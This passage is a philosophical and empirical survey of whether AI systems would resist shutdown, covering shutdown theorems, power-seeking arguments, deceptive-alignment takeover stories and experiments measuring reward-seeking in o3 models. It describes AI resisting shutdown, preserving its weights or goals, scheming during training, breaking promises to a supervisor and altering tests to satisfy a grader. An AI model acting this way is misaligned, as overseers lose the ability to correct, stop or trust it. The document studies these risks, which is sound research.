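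The theorem is correct, but using it to predict what AI systems will do requires several assumptions. One is that the agent acts optimally. Another is that its rewards could just as easily have been assigned to outcomes in any other arrangement. Thorstad doubts this second assumption. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap these numbers on paper, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, if developers train a system to shut down when asked, shutdown will not have a typical reward.

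The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a place called Dreamland, where the agent can move between many harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. Suppose that Dreamland offers ten end states in the example above, against three for staying active. The best of the 13 is now in Dreamland ten times out of 13, or about 77 per cent of the time. Believing this figure would mean that we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. We could object that a clever agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, but then we give up the kind of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. This seems a good reason not to read "three times in four" as a forecast.

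Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorem concerns shutdown, not the disempowerment of humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But this isn't a problem for the second premise, which is about survival.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the approach to trained agents in 2023. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour on the states it visited in training, which leaves open how it values new states. If a learned reward function favours shutdown in a new state, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives an equally likely function that favours staying on, provided that the agent is patient enough. When there are many such states, few of the possible agents favour shutdown.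 Thorstad replies that training does carry over to new cases. For example, someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one and could do many things with it. The reply is persuasive about theft, but it is less clear that ordinary training includes much that resembles a request to shut down during an important task. Thorstad accepts that this would be a reasonable worry, although the theorem isn't about it.

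### Thornley's shutdown theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers the preferences an agent actually has instead of counting the ones it might have had. Thornley begins by noting that a game-playing program like MuZero has no information about people's ability to turn it off and couldn't stop them, so its preferences don't affect whether it gets turned off. A more powerful agent might have that information and be able to interfere.

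In Thornley's set-up, such an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose that the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The choice affects nothing except these chances. The theorem has six conditions:

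- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which other prospects are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
- If it is indifferent between two possible results, it doesn't mind if some of the probability moves from one to the other.
- It plans by backward induction, predicting what it would do later and using the prediction to choose now.
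- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results.

Suppose the agent prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button to the one it expects if somebody does. Trying to prevent a press gives it a 90 per cent chance of the outcome it prefers, compared with 50 per cent if it leaves the button alone. Because it has no objection to manipulating the button as such, it will reliably try to prevent a press. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers the button pressed will reliably try to cause a press. The theorem therefore supports self-preservation only for agents that expect a better outcome from staying on.

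The theorem's conditions are weaker than the four axioms of expected utility theory. They don't include completeness, so the theorem also covers some agents with gaps in their preferences. It could therefore apply to AI systems even if they aren't utility maximisers.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have a preference about whether someone presses the button. The third implies that patient agents will accept losses now to influence whether someone presses it later, and that more patient agents will accept greater losses. Thornley presents the theorems' conditions as a guide for designers, since we can be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button only if we are sure that it violates at least one of them. But a first look turned up no condition that designers could clearly train a useful agent to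 violate and whose violation would clearly help.

Thorstad objects that this set-up leaves out the request to stop. His dog picks up something disgusting on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, he prefers to drop it, and does. An AI system could have similar conditional preferences, so even if we know it would rather stay on, we don't know what it would do when asked to stop.

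A request can change an agent's choice either by giving it information, as in the off-switch game, or because the agent cares about the request for its own sake. In the first case, suppose the agent with the task worth 10 doesn't value compliance, and that shutting down now means abandoning the task. Shutting down is worth 0, and carrying on is worth 9. An urgent request leads the agent to think that carrying on has a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −200. The expected loss is 10, so carrying on is now worth 9 − 10 = −1, and the agent shuts down. An agent that cares about a request for its own sake isn't indifferent between ignoring it and honouring it, so it violates Thornley's last condition.

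Both answers depend on what the agent values. A robot that cared only about coffee would learn nothing relevant from a warning that people were in danger. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what we want, and hard to train them specifically not to tamper with the button. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything we want is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Neither disputes the theorem, but they disagree about how likely AI systems are to satisfy its conditions in the cases that matter most.

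The gaps in preferences that Thornley defends also offer a way to build a competent agent that doesn't tend to prolong its own existence. The agent has preferences between two possible futures only if they are the same length. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) trained agents along these lines in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could step on a button that delayed shutdown. The training rewarded agents for being equally likely to have a short run or a long one, and for collecting as many coins as they could in either case. The agents came close to the best possible results on both counts.

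Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press it whenever the extra time lets it collect more coins. A specially trained agent presses it about half the time, no matter how many coins it gives up. Thorstad thinks this sacrifices a lot for safety, since longer runs are often more useful. The agent also still delays its shutdown about half the time, so it isn't obedient. But the example shows that an agent can be good at its task without preferring to run longer.

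### Agents with random desires

Gallow examines Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than another to satisfy Sia, and we can't infer how much Sia values one outcome from how much it values others. Gallow proves that, in a single decision between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. So if carrying on leads to no further choices, Sia is as likely to prefer shutting down as carrying on.

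Critics have replied that this misses the point of the thesis, which is that survival puts an agent in a better position to act later. Gallow does consider decisions with several stages, and finds that Sia is more likely to choose options that allow more choices later. As in the example with three end states, this is because the best of several possibilities will usually beat a single one.

However, this is a bias towards having choices, and it can conflict with staying alive. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and guarantees survival, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again. Only one of Sia's plans takes the safe option at the start, and all the others begin with a round of roulette. If Sia picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it, Sia is much more likely to play roulette than to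 take the safe option.

The case is artificial, since shutdown ordinarily removes all of a system's later choices and the usual ways of staying on don't. It shows that survival doesn't always keep a system's options open, but not that such exceptions are common. Gallow's broader point is that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

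*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by Christian Tarsney, gives a qualified defence of the thesis. Tarsney also assumes that we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes and that it maximises expected utility. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about. If one position makes available every lottery that another does, and others too, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, so that the agent can improve a little on any lottery it could otherwise have had, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some small risk or loss to do so.

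Survival fits this description quite well. An agent that has been destroyed can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery left. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, or it can try for a better one. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that survival is a convergent goal.

The argument depends on the step about "doing nothing". When the owner of the robot that values obedience presses the switch, the robot can either shut down, or disable the switch and stand idle. The coffee goes undelivered either way, but the robot obeys its owner only if it shuts down. Because it values obedience, surviving doesn't give it everything it could have had by shutting down. Tarsney accepts that agents may have preferences about their own actions, in which case no goal is certain to be convergent. But he thinks that if we know nothing about an agent,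 an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so such preferences needn't remove the tendency overall.

A further difficulty is that most real choices give an agent more of one kind of power and less of another. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. An agent that finds only one outcome bad gets an expected utility of 1 from the first ability and 5/6 from the second. An agent that finds only one outcome good gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So we can't say which ability random agents will tend to prefer without knowing more about their goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

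If resisting shutdown means losing its owners' help, an AI system must choose between keeping its ability to act and keeping access to their money, repairs and goodwill. Tarsney thinks the tendency to seek power is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such an agent could get almost anything it wanted and would have to give up less. If AI systems instead live in a world where many others also have power, as people do now, the tendency may be relatively little help in predicting their behaviour.

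### Rough planning is enough

Defenders of the second premise don't need AI systems to calculate expected utilities exactly. The agent with the task worth 10 could misjudge each of its chances of success by as much as 0.1 and, if it cared only about the task, would still prevent shutdown. At worst, it would estimate its chance of success as 0.8 if it prevented shutdown and 0.7 if it allowed shutdown. An agent that compared just two or three plans using rough guesses would usually reach the same decision, because the advantage of staying on is often large.

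*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) explains why planners in particular might reason this way. It distinguishes power over resources that matter to humanity from what it calls goal robustness, which is being in a position to achieve a goal even if circumstances change. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, her position is more robust because she can still get there if the bus breaks down. Chess players try to control the centre early in a game for the same reason. They can't foresee the winning moves, but they expect a strong position to help whatever their opponent does.

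Some goals require little preparation for the unexpected. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home can just make one. Preparation matters more when a goal is more distant and the steps towards it are harder to predict. Continuing to exist is about the most general preparation there is, and Levinstein and Rushing expect an advanced AI system to want itself, or a successor with the same ends, to survive at least until it has fully achieved what it wants.

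Levinstein and Rushing are much less sure that an advanced AI system would try to take over the world. A great mathematician, for example, wants to stay alive and needs some money for food and shelter. She would cross the street for ten million dollars, but she may not want to spend years getting rich when she could be proving theorems. Similarly, whether an AI system would seize resources depends on its goals, its abilities and its other options. Levinstein and Rushing estimate a chance of about 25 per cent that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

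Sharadin makes a related distinction between having a reason to do something and having a reason to do it instead of something else. Bostrom's thesis relies on the idea that some actions promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that if promoting a goal means making it more likely, an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. Opening an umbrella promotes staying dry compared with standing in the rain, but not compared with standing under a canopy. Suppose that cooking and eating people would help Brett with nearly all his goals, compared with cooking and eating poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if those are his only two options.

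Sharadin argues against the claim that almost any agent has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Having that much would help with almost any goal if the alternative were having nothing, but agents rarely face that choice. It often doesn't help more than having a moderate amount would. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

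This objection is weaker against the claim that an agent would try to survive, because an agent that resists shutdown is clearly choosing between being on and being off. It is stronger against claims about how the agent would try to survive. A coding agent with ten minutes of work left may do better if it stays on, but copying itself to a thousand servers would hardly make it more likely to finish than asking its user for ten more minutes. An agent has fewer moderate alternatives if its task will take a century and people are determined to shut it down.

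### Keeping a goal and keeping going

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes goal preservation, or acting to keep one's present goals from being changed. People often mention it together with self-preservation, but an agent can have one without the other. A coffee robot could let its owners give it a new task and still resist being turned off. It could also accept shutdown after making sure that another robot would deliver the coffee.

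Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it would choose *a*. If Sia keeps its desires, it gets whichever of the two outcomes it values more. If it changes them, it gets *a* with changed desires, which counts as a separate outcome. When the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the better of the first two will beat the third two-thirds of the time. So Sia is more likely to keep its desires, even though it may care about the change itself.

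Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rational agents have to preserve their goals. They distinguish between choosing suitable means to an end and choosing ends for good reasons, and Bostrom's thesis concerns only the first. An agent is irrational in its choice of means if it fails to take a means that its goal requires. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. For example, someone who stops wanting to be a doctor isn't irrational in this sense for dropping out of medical school.

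This is convincing when a goal simply lapses, but harder to accept when an agent plans the change in advance. Suppose a robot wants to deliver coffee and knows that pressing a certain button will make it want tea instead. Before pressing it, the robot still wants to deliver coffee and can foresee that pressing it will mean less coffee. If it chooses by comparing results, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does, it will not press the button. A commenter on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion of the article, suspected that the whole debate was about words, and said that the systems to fear are ones that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, whether or not we call that a goal.

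Even if the argument from the timing problem succeeds, it doesn't refute the second premise. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee still has that goal until someone turns it off, and staying on would serve that goal. The argument does matter for how AI systems might respond to retraining, because developers who want to correct a system usually want to change its goals, not just stop it. If agents needn't preserve their goals, some might accept correction even though they would resist being switched off permanently.

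### What the system would preserve

The coffee robot has one body, so its survival is easy to define. For an AI system that runs as software, self-preservation might mean keeping a particular copy running. It might instead mean preserving the weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, which someone can store on a disk and use to run the system again. Or it might mean ensuring that some successor keeps pursuing the same goal.

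The instrumental argument supports preserving whichever of these the goal needs. Suppose the agent with the task worth 10 knows that if someone stops it, its owners will immediately start another copy with a 0.9 chance of finishing the task. Preventing shutdown then gains it nothing, so even the slightest preference for compliance would make it stop. An agent whose goal is for the work to get done might let any number of copies be shut down this way. It might even delete itself to free memory for a faster program with the same goal.

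An agent whose owners plan to replace it with a model that has different goals has a reason to protect its weights, or at least to make sure that its successor shares its goals. It still needn't care about the copy now running. By contrast, an agent whose goal was to finish the task *itself* would have a reason to keep going even if a replacement could do the work better, unless it regarded the replacement as itself.

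What counts as evidence of self-preservation depends on which kind of survival is meant. If an agent stops its process when asked but first leaves instructions for the next copy to continue, it has given up one kind of survival and protected another. An agent that copies its weights to a new computer may be trying to preserve itself, or may only be trying to preserve the work. The two can be equally troublesome for people who want to stop the work, because turning off one copy doesn't help if others carry on.

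### Which goals make the premise true

An instrumental goal can't strictly be an agent's top priority, because the agent pursues it only as far as it serves another goal. The coffee robot would wear out its last battery if that were the only way to deliver the coffee. Taken literally, then, the second premise is true only of systems that value survival for its own sake above everything else. Defenders need the weaker premise that the system will protect itself when people try to turn it off, even if this seriously harms those people.

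Being goal-directed in the outcome sense or the predictive sense doesn't make this weaker premise true, as the coffee cart and the chess program show.

Systems that plan are the most plausible candidates for self-preservation, but planning alone isn't enough. The planner's model must include its own shutdown and some way of preventing it. Shutdown must also set back the planner's goal, which requires that the goal is unfinished and that no copy, successor or human will do the job equally well. The planner must also value the goal more than everything it would give up by resisting, including any value it places on doing what people ask. If these conditions hold, rough planning is enough for self-preservation, even if the planner violates some axioms of expected utility theory.

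Beyond these conditions, being a maximiser does little to determine whether a system preserves itself. A maximiser whose utility function gives enough weight to compliance will turn itself off more reliably than a less consistent planner would. If its utility function counts only success at the task, it will resist shutdown even to raise its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, provided resisting has no downside for the task.

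The premise is nearly true of systems that are goal-directed in the far-reaching sense. Their goals take a long time to finish, so shutdown nearly always threatens them, and a system prepared to use extreme means has already set aside most other considerations. The exceptions are systems that can rely on successors and systems whose long-term goal includes keeping humans in control. A large goal isn't enough by itself to make a system resist shutdown. For example, someone could hope to end world poverty but still stop if the people she was trying to help asked her to.

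## What training and the market select for

A planner protects itself only if shutdown would set back a goal it values enough. Whether AI systems will have such goals depends on how companies train them and what customers pay for. These are two of the three forces Grace listed in support of the first premise.

### Services and agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler made the best-known case that market demand needn't produce goal-directed AI. He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translation or engineering design. Some of these services would develop new ones. A translation system might know a great deal about the world, because good translation requires it, but its job would end once it had produced the text. A planning service could offer people several plans and leave the choice to them.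 Drexler argued that people could have the benefits of superintelligent AI without building a general agent with long-term goals, though he didn't deny that someone could build one.

The market has since moved towards agents that work through whole jobs on their own, and the jobs are getting longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated time horizons for the evaluation group METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

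AI progress is slower on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer horizons are evidence that agents are goal-directed in the outcome sense and, to some extent, in the planning sense. They are little evidence of goal-directedness in the far-reaching sense, because 27 hours is how long a person would need for the task, not how far ahead the agent looks. For example, a long novel might take a human translator a year, but a program could translate it one page at a time without considering anything beyond the current page.

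Drexler's model was a poor guide to the kind of product people would buy, but the jobs people give to agents are still mostly bounded. Customers also have reasons to want an agent that stops when told to, for instance when it is running up a bill or editing the wrong files. Demand for agents that can work longer without help is therefore not demand for agents that resist shutdown, though a company trying to meet that demand might produce agents that do resist it.

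### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the ability to finish long tasks is hard to separate from goal-directedness. He makes the case in a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*. Wanting something in this sense is almost exactly the same as being goal-directed in the outcome sense. Soares argues that long tasks in the real world keep going wrong in unforeseen ways, so a system that finishes them must repeatedly notice that its plan has failed and find another route to the same target. In 2023, language models were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and Soares regarded these as aspects of the same fact. On that view, METR's later figures suggest that models have begun to want things in this sense.

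If wanting an outcome only means reliably bringing it about, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, and the house-tidier from Grace's essay wants a tidy house. Soares also claims, more worryingly, that a system this persistent probably contains something that steers strategically towards particular states of the world. Those states, he adds, need not be the ones its trainers intended, because training rewards success, and a mix of aims that usually go along with success would earn the same reward.

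In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument for general readers. They argue that training a system to succeed at hard problems strengthens whatever habits of persistence led to success, until it behaves as though it wants things. They don't claim that it must have feelings, since a chess program defends its queen without any. They use natural selection to show how the system's aims could differ from the intended ones. Selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but people today also enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories.

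Critics reply that a model can be extremely capable without having any preferences about the world. Before developers train it to act as an assistant, a language model has learned to continue almost any text, from chemistry papers to crime novels. It predicts the next word very well but shows no sign of wanting the events it describes to happen. Someone can prompt it to play a character who wants something, but then the goal comes from the prompt. The critics agree that a system that keeps correcting its course towards a target will tend to be better at reaching it, but they deny that this gives every capable system an internal reason to become like that.

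However, they accept that a system would probably become like that if it were trained largely by rewarding distant results. Developers now do far more training of this kind than they did in 2023. Customers will also pay for agents, and it is easy to turn a predictor with no goals of its own into one. The remaining objection is about where an agent's goals come from. They might come from its instructions and change with every task, or training might have built them in.

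### Goals that outlast the task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* discusses this distinction. It accepts that AI systems will have goals in one useful sense, but doubts that they will have the kind that the best-known catastrophe stories require. It begins with a rat that has learned to take three steps forward and push a lever when it hears a note. If the experimenters then put the rat six steps from the lever, most of us would expect it to walk there, because we think of it as trying to get food. If it were only repeating a routine, it would take three steps and paw at the air.

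According to the essay, this expectation rests on two properties, internal coherence and behavioural flexibility. A system is internally coherent in a given range of circumstances if its parts work together towards some end. An ant carrying a certain parasite lacks this coherence. It looks for food like any other ant, but every night it climbs to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and so help the parasite complete its life cycle. A system is behaviourally flexible if it can get round obstacles. A cactus is coherent but not flexible, since it keeps growing spines in a greenhouse where nothing will try to eat it.

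Companies train language models for both properties. They want a model to work towards whatever the user has asked for, and to try something else if its code doesn't run. The essay therefore predicts that future models will have goals in this sense, which combines the outcome and predictive senses.

It then considers two stories in which AI takes over. In deceptive alignment, which the AI researcher Evan Hubinger has defended in most detail, a model acquires a long-term goal that its developers didn't intend, learns that it is in training, and behaves well only because this serves that goal. In reward maximisation, described by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the model comes to value reward itself and, once it is out of human control, takes over to secure more reward.

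According to the essay, both stories assume Consequentialist Planning. A model is a consequentialist planner if it has preferences about outcomes and chooses its actions because it judges that they will best satisfy those preferences. The preferences must also stay much the same from one training episode (one attempt at a task) to the next, and extend beyond the end of the episode.

The two conditions on preferences can come apart. A model that has to get someone to a meeting next Thursday has a goal that lies well beyond the end of the conversation, and might set reminders to achieve it. But if its next task is to investigate a scientific question, it has no further interest in the meeting. The essay distinguishes two claims about such a model:

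- In every episode, there is some outcome that the model pursues.
- There is some outcome that the model pursues in every episode.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as "everyone has a mother" doesn't imply "someone is everyone's mother". Evidence that models do flexible, competent work supports the first claim, but the takeover stories depend on the second.

Some of Yudkowsky's remarks suggest a reply. On this view, a model that behaves well across thousands of different tasks must have some stable criterion for choosing between actions, and if its work is useful, that criterion must also take account of what happens in the world afterwards. The essay accepts both points. But the criterion might be something like "do what the user asks, helpfully and honestly", and a model could apply this in every episode without favouring the same state of the world each time.

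Another reply is that a model given a temporary goal by a prompt might try to preserve that goal, which would make it permanent. The essay's answer is close to Thorstad's point about robbing banks. Keeping the goal would help the model achieve it, but a model that also cares about serving its users may have better reasons to let it go.

Temporary goals aren't necessarily safe, though. A commenter on the essay imagined a page of innocuous text with an unlucky typo that turns one copy of a model into a paperclip maximiser. That copy hacks into other computers and gives the same page to many more copies. Their goal depends on the prompt, but it persists because they prevent the prompt from changing.

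The argument that an AI would resist being shut down also assumes less about its goals than the takeover stories do. Suppose Russell's coffee robot gets a new errand every morning and cares only about the current one. While fetching the coffee, it still has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off. That reason disappears once it delivers the coffee, so it wouldn't spend months hiding its aims or object if its owners planned to replace it next year. An agent without lasting preferences could therefore be dangerous to interrupt, but it would have much less reason to scheme.

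### Whether lasting goals are simpler

The main argument that training will produce lasting preferences is based on simplicity. Neural networks tend to learn patterns that cover many of their training examples, which largely explains why they work on new ones. Hubinger and others argue that an unlimited goal is a pattern of this kind. "Make diamonds" is a simpler rule than "make diamonds until the episode ends, and ignore them after that". If both rules would earn the same score in training, the network is more likely to learn the simpler one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo similarly suggests that desirable outcomes are much easier to specify than constraints, including obedience.

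*Two Tales of AI Takeover* objects that this reasoning assumes what it is supposed to show, namely that a model starts with a broad goal and then has to store a limit on it. Many goals are limited from the start, such as baking bread, winning a particular chess match or booking appointments that don't clash. Someone who wants to win a particular match doesn't have a permanent desire to win and a rule that cancels it when the match ends.

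A model that pretends to help for the sake of a long-term goal may be more complicated overall than one that simply tries to help, even if its goal is simpler. Both need to work out what the user wants and how to provide it. The pretender also has to store the long-term goal, work out from it that it should behave well today, and watch for the moment when it could safely stop. This extra machinery doesn't improve its score in training, so training doesn't select for it and may tend to remove it.

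Defenders of the takeover story also argue that possible deceptive models outnumber possible honest ones, because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well during training, while only a very specific goal amounts to wanting what humans want. The researcher Quintin Pope parodied this argument with a hypothetical image generator that secretly draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws what the user asked for. It could draw countless different llamas, and there is only one way to draw none, but nobody expects image generators to work this way. The number of possible long-term goals matters only if we already have a reason to think the model will have one.

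The story about reward has a different weakness, which is that reward doesn't exist outside training. It is a number that a program uses during training to decide how to adjust the network. To want more reward after release, the model would have to extend the concept to something that still exists, such as a figure stored in a particular data centre. It could just as well go back to the sort of behaviour that used to earn reward.

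These objections show that the arguments from simplicity and counting are incomplete, but they don't show that lasting goals are unlikely. Both sides are guessing at how hard it is for a network to represent different goals, and nobody has a good way to measure that, so experiments on real training runs are a better guide.

### Training and the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is often a program that runs tests on code the model wrote. A model could learn from this to do what its developers want, or it could learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which is called reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

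Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a single run of reinforcement learning, which included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents for one copy described a world in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then measured:

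gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions if the grader prefers loops)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference when it conflicts with the users'. Changing only the beliefs about the grader wouldn't have been enough, because a model might infer that users share the grader's preference and write comprehensions to satisfy the users instead.

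The researchers did this for three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that served as a control. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more than the earliest did, whichever party it was paired with. Little changed in pairings without the grader, so training hadn't just made the model more sensitive to preferences in general. The rise was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less certain on some other tests, including one in which the model worked as an agent.

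A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and it could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
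|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before reading any of the documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

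Models that had learned to cheat were even more sensitive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tasks by altering the tests. On short problems, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were 15 and 2 points.

The main results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, so they may not generalise. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate them on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after the same type of reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear, perhaps because Olmo's training didn't make it a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably,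 and they warn that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents failed to change its behaviour as intended.

The results are evidence that o3 is goal-directed in a fairly demanding version of the predictive sense. Like Shah's game with reversed rules, the experiment tested the model where two descriptions of its goal lead to different predictions, and "trying to satisfy the grader" predicted its behavior well. Some of the model's written reasoning also suggests planning. In one example, it evaluates an honest admission of failure, predicts that the grader would not accept it, and breaks the promise.

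The experiment doesn't show whether the goal lasts beyond the episode. A model might side with the grader because it wants approval for its own sake, or because it wants to avoid being changed by training. Only the second model would be protecting a longer-term goal. For a model that cares about its score on the current task, whether it has a reason to preserve itself depends on what it believes about the grader. It has a reason to prevent an interruption if it thinks the grader counts only finished work, but a reason to stop if it thinks the grader rewards stopping on request.

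### Why some traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait spread or die out. The researchers confirmed the framework in experiments on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

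Suppose developers divide 10,000 training attempts equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that helps with only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 attempts. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward, can earn it in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the training is diverse enough. The diversity required roughly follows a power law, which means that each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the required diversity is multiplied by a roughly constant factor.

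The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains an equation for how one behaviour spreads. Suppose that a fraction π of a model's attempts show the behaviour, and that these attempts score higher than the others by an average of g, after the training program has shifted the scores so that their mean is zero. Attempts with the behaviour then score (1 − π)g on average, and attempts without it score −πg. Each group pushes the model towards itself in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average score. The push towards the behaviour is proportional to π(1 − π)g, and the push away from the alternative is the same size. Adding the two gives:

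dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here L is the logarithm of the odds of the behaviour, π/(1 − π), and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. If the behaviour never occurs, or makes no difference to the score, the right-hand side is zero and the behaviour doesn't spread. Rare behaviours also spread slowly at first. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that initially occurs in 1 in 1,000 attempts takes about nine times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that initially occurs in 1 in 100.

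The developers of Beam found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted changes in their model's behaviour better than starting frequency alone. They could also predict how much a change to the reward would suppress bad behaviour.

These results weaken the case for Consequentialist Planning as a product of reinforcement learning. If a model whose only goal is its current task and a model with a lasting goal get the same scores, then g is zero and the equation gives no reason to expect either to spread at the expense of the other. A lasting goal would have to raise the score or come from something else, such as a bias towards simplicity. Reward-seeking works on many tasks and has an advantage wherever the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit. So training seems more likely to produce systems that pursue the grader's approval than ones that pursue a single distant state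 of the world, although a reward-seeking system might become the latter if it came to pursue approval in the far future.

### Selection for survival itself

Selection might also favour survival directly, without giving a system any goal that survival serves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will differ from each other, that new ones will inherit features from old ones, and that some will spread more than others. These conditions are enough for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI systems that behave selfishly. If he is right, the systems in use after many generations will include many that were hard to remove. They wouldn't need to be able to plan, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without planning.

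Drexler disagrees. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that people base their expectations of AI systems on animals, even though evolution selected animals for survival and developers select AI systems for how well they perform tasks. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich make a related reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), comparing the development of AI to domestication. Wild cattle had to look after themselves, but farmers decided which of their descendants would breed and tended not to choose bulls that attacked people. A company likewise decides which version of a model to keep, and can drop any that customers find useless or alarming.

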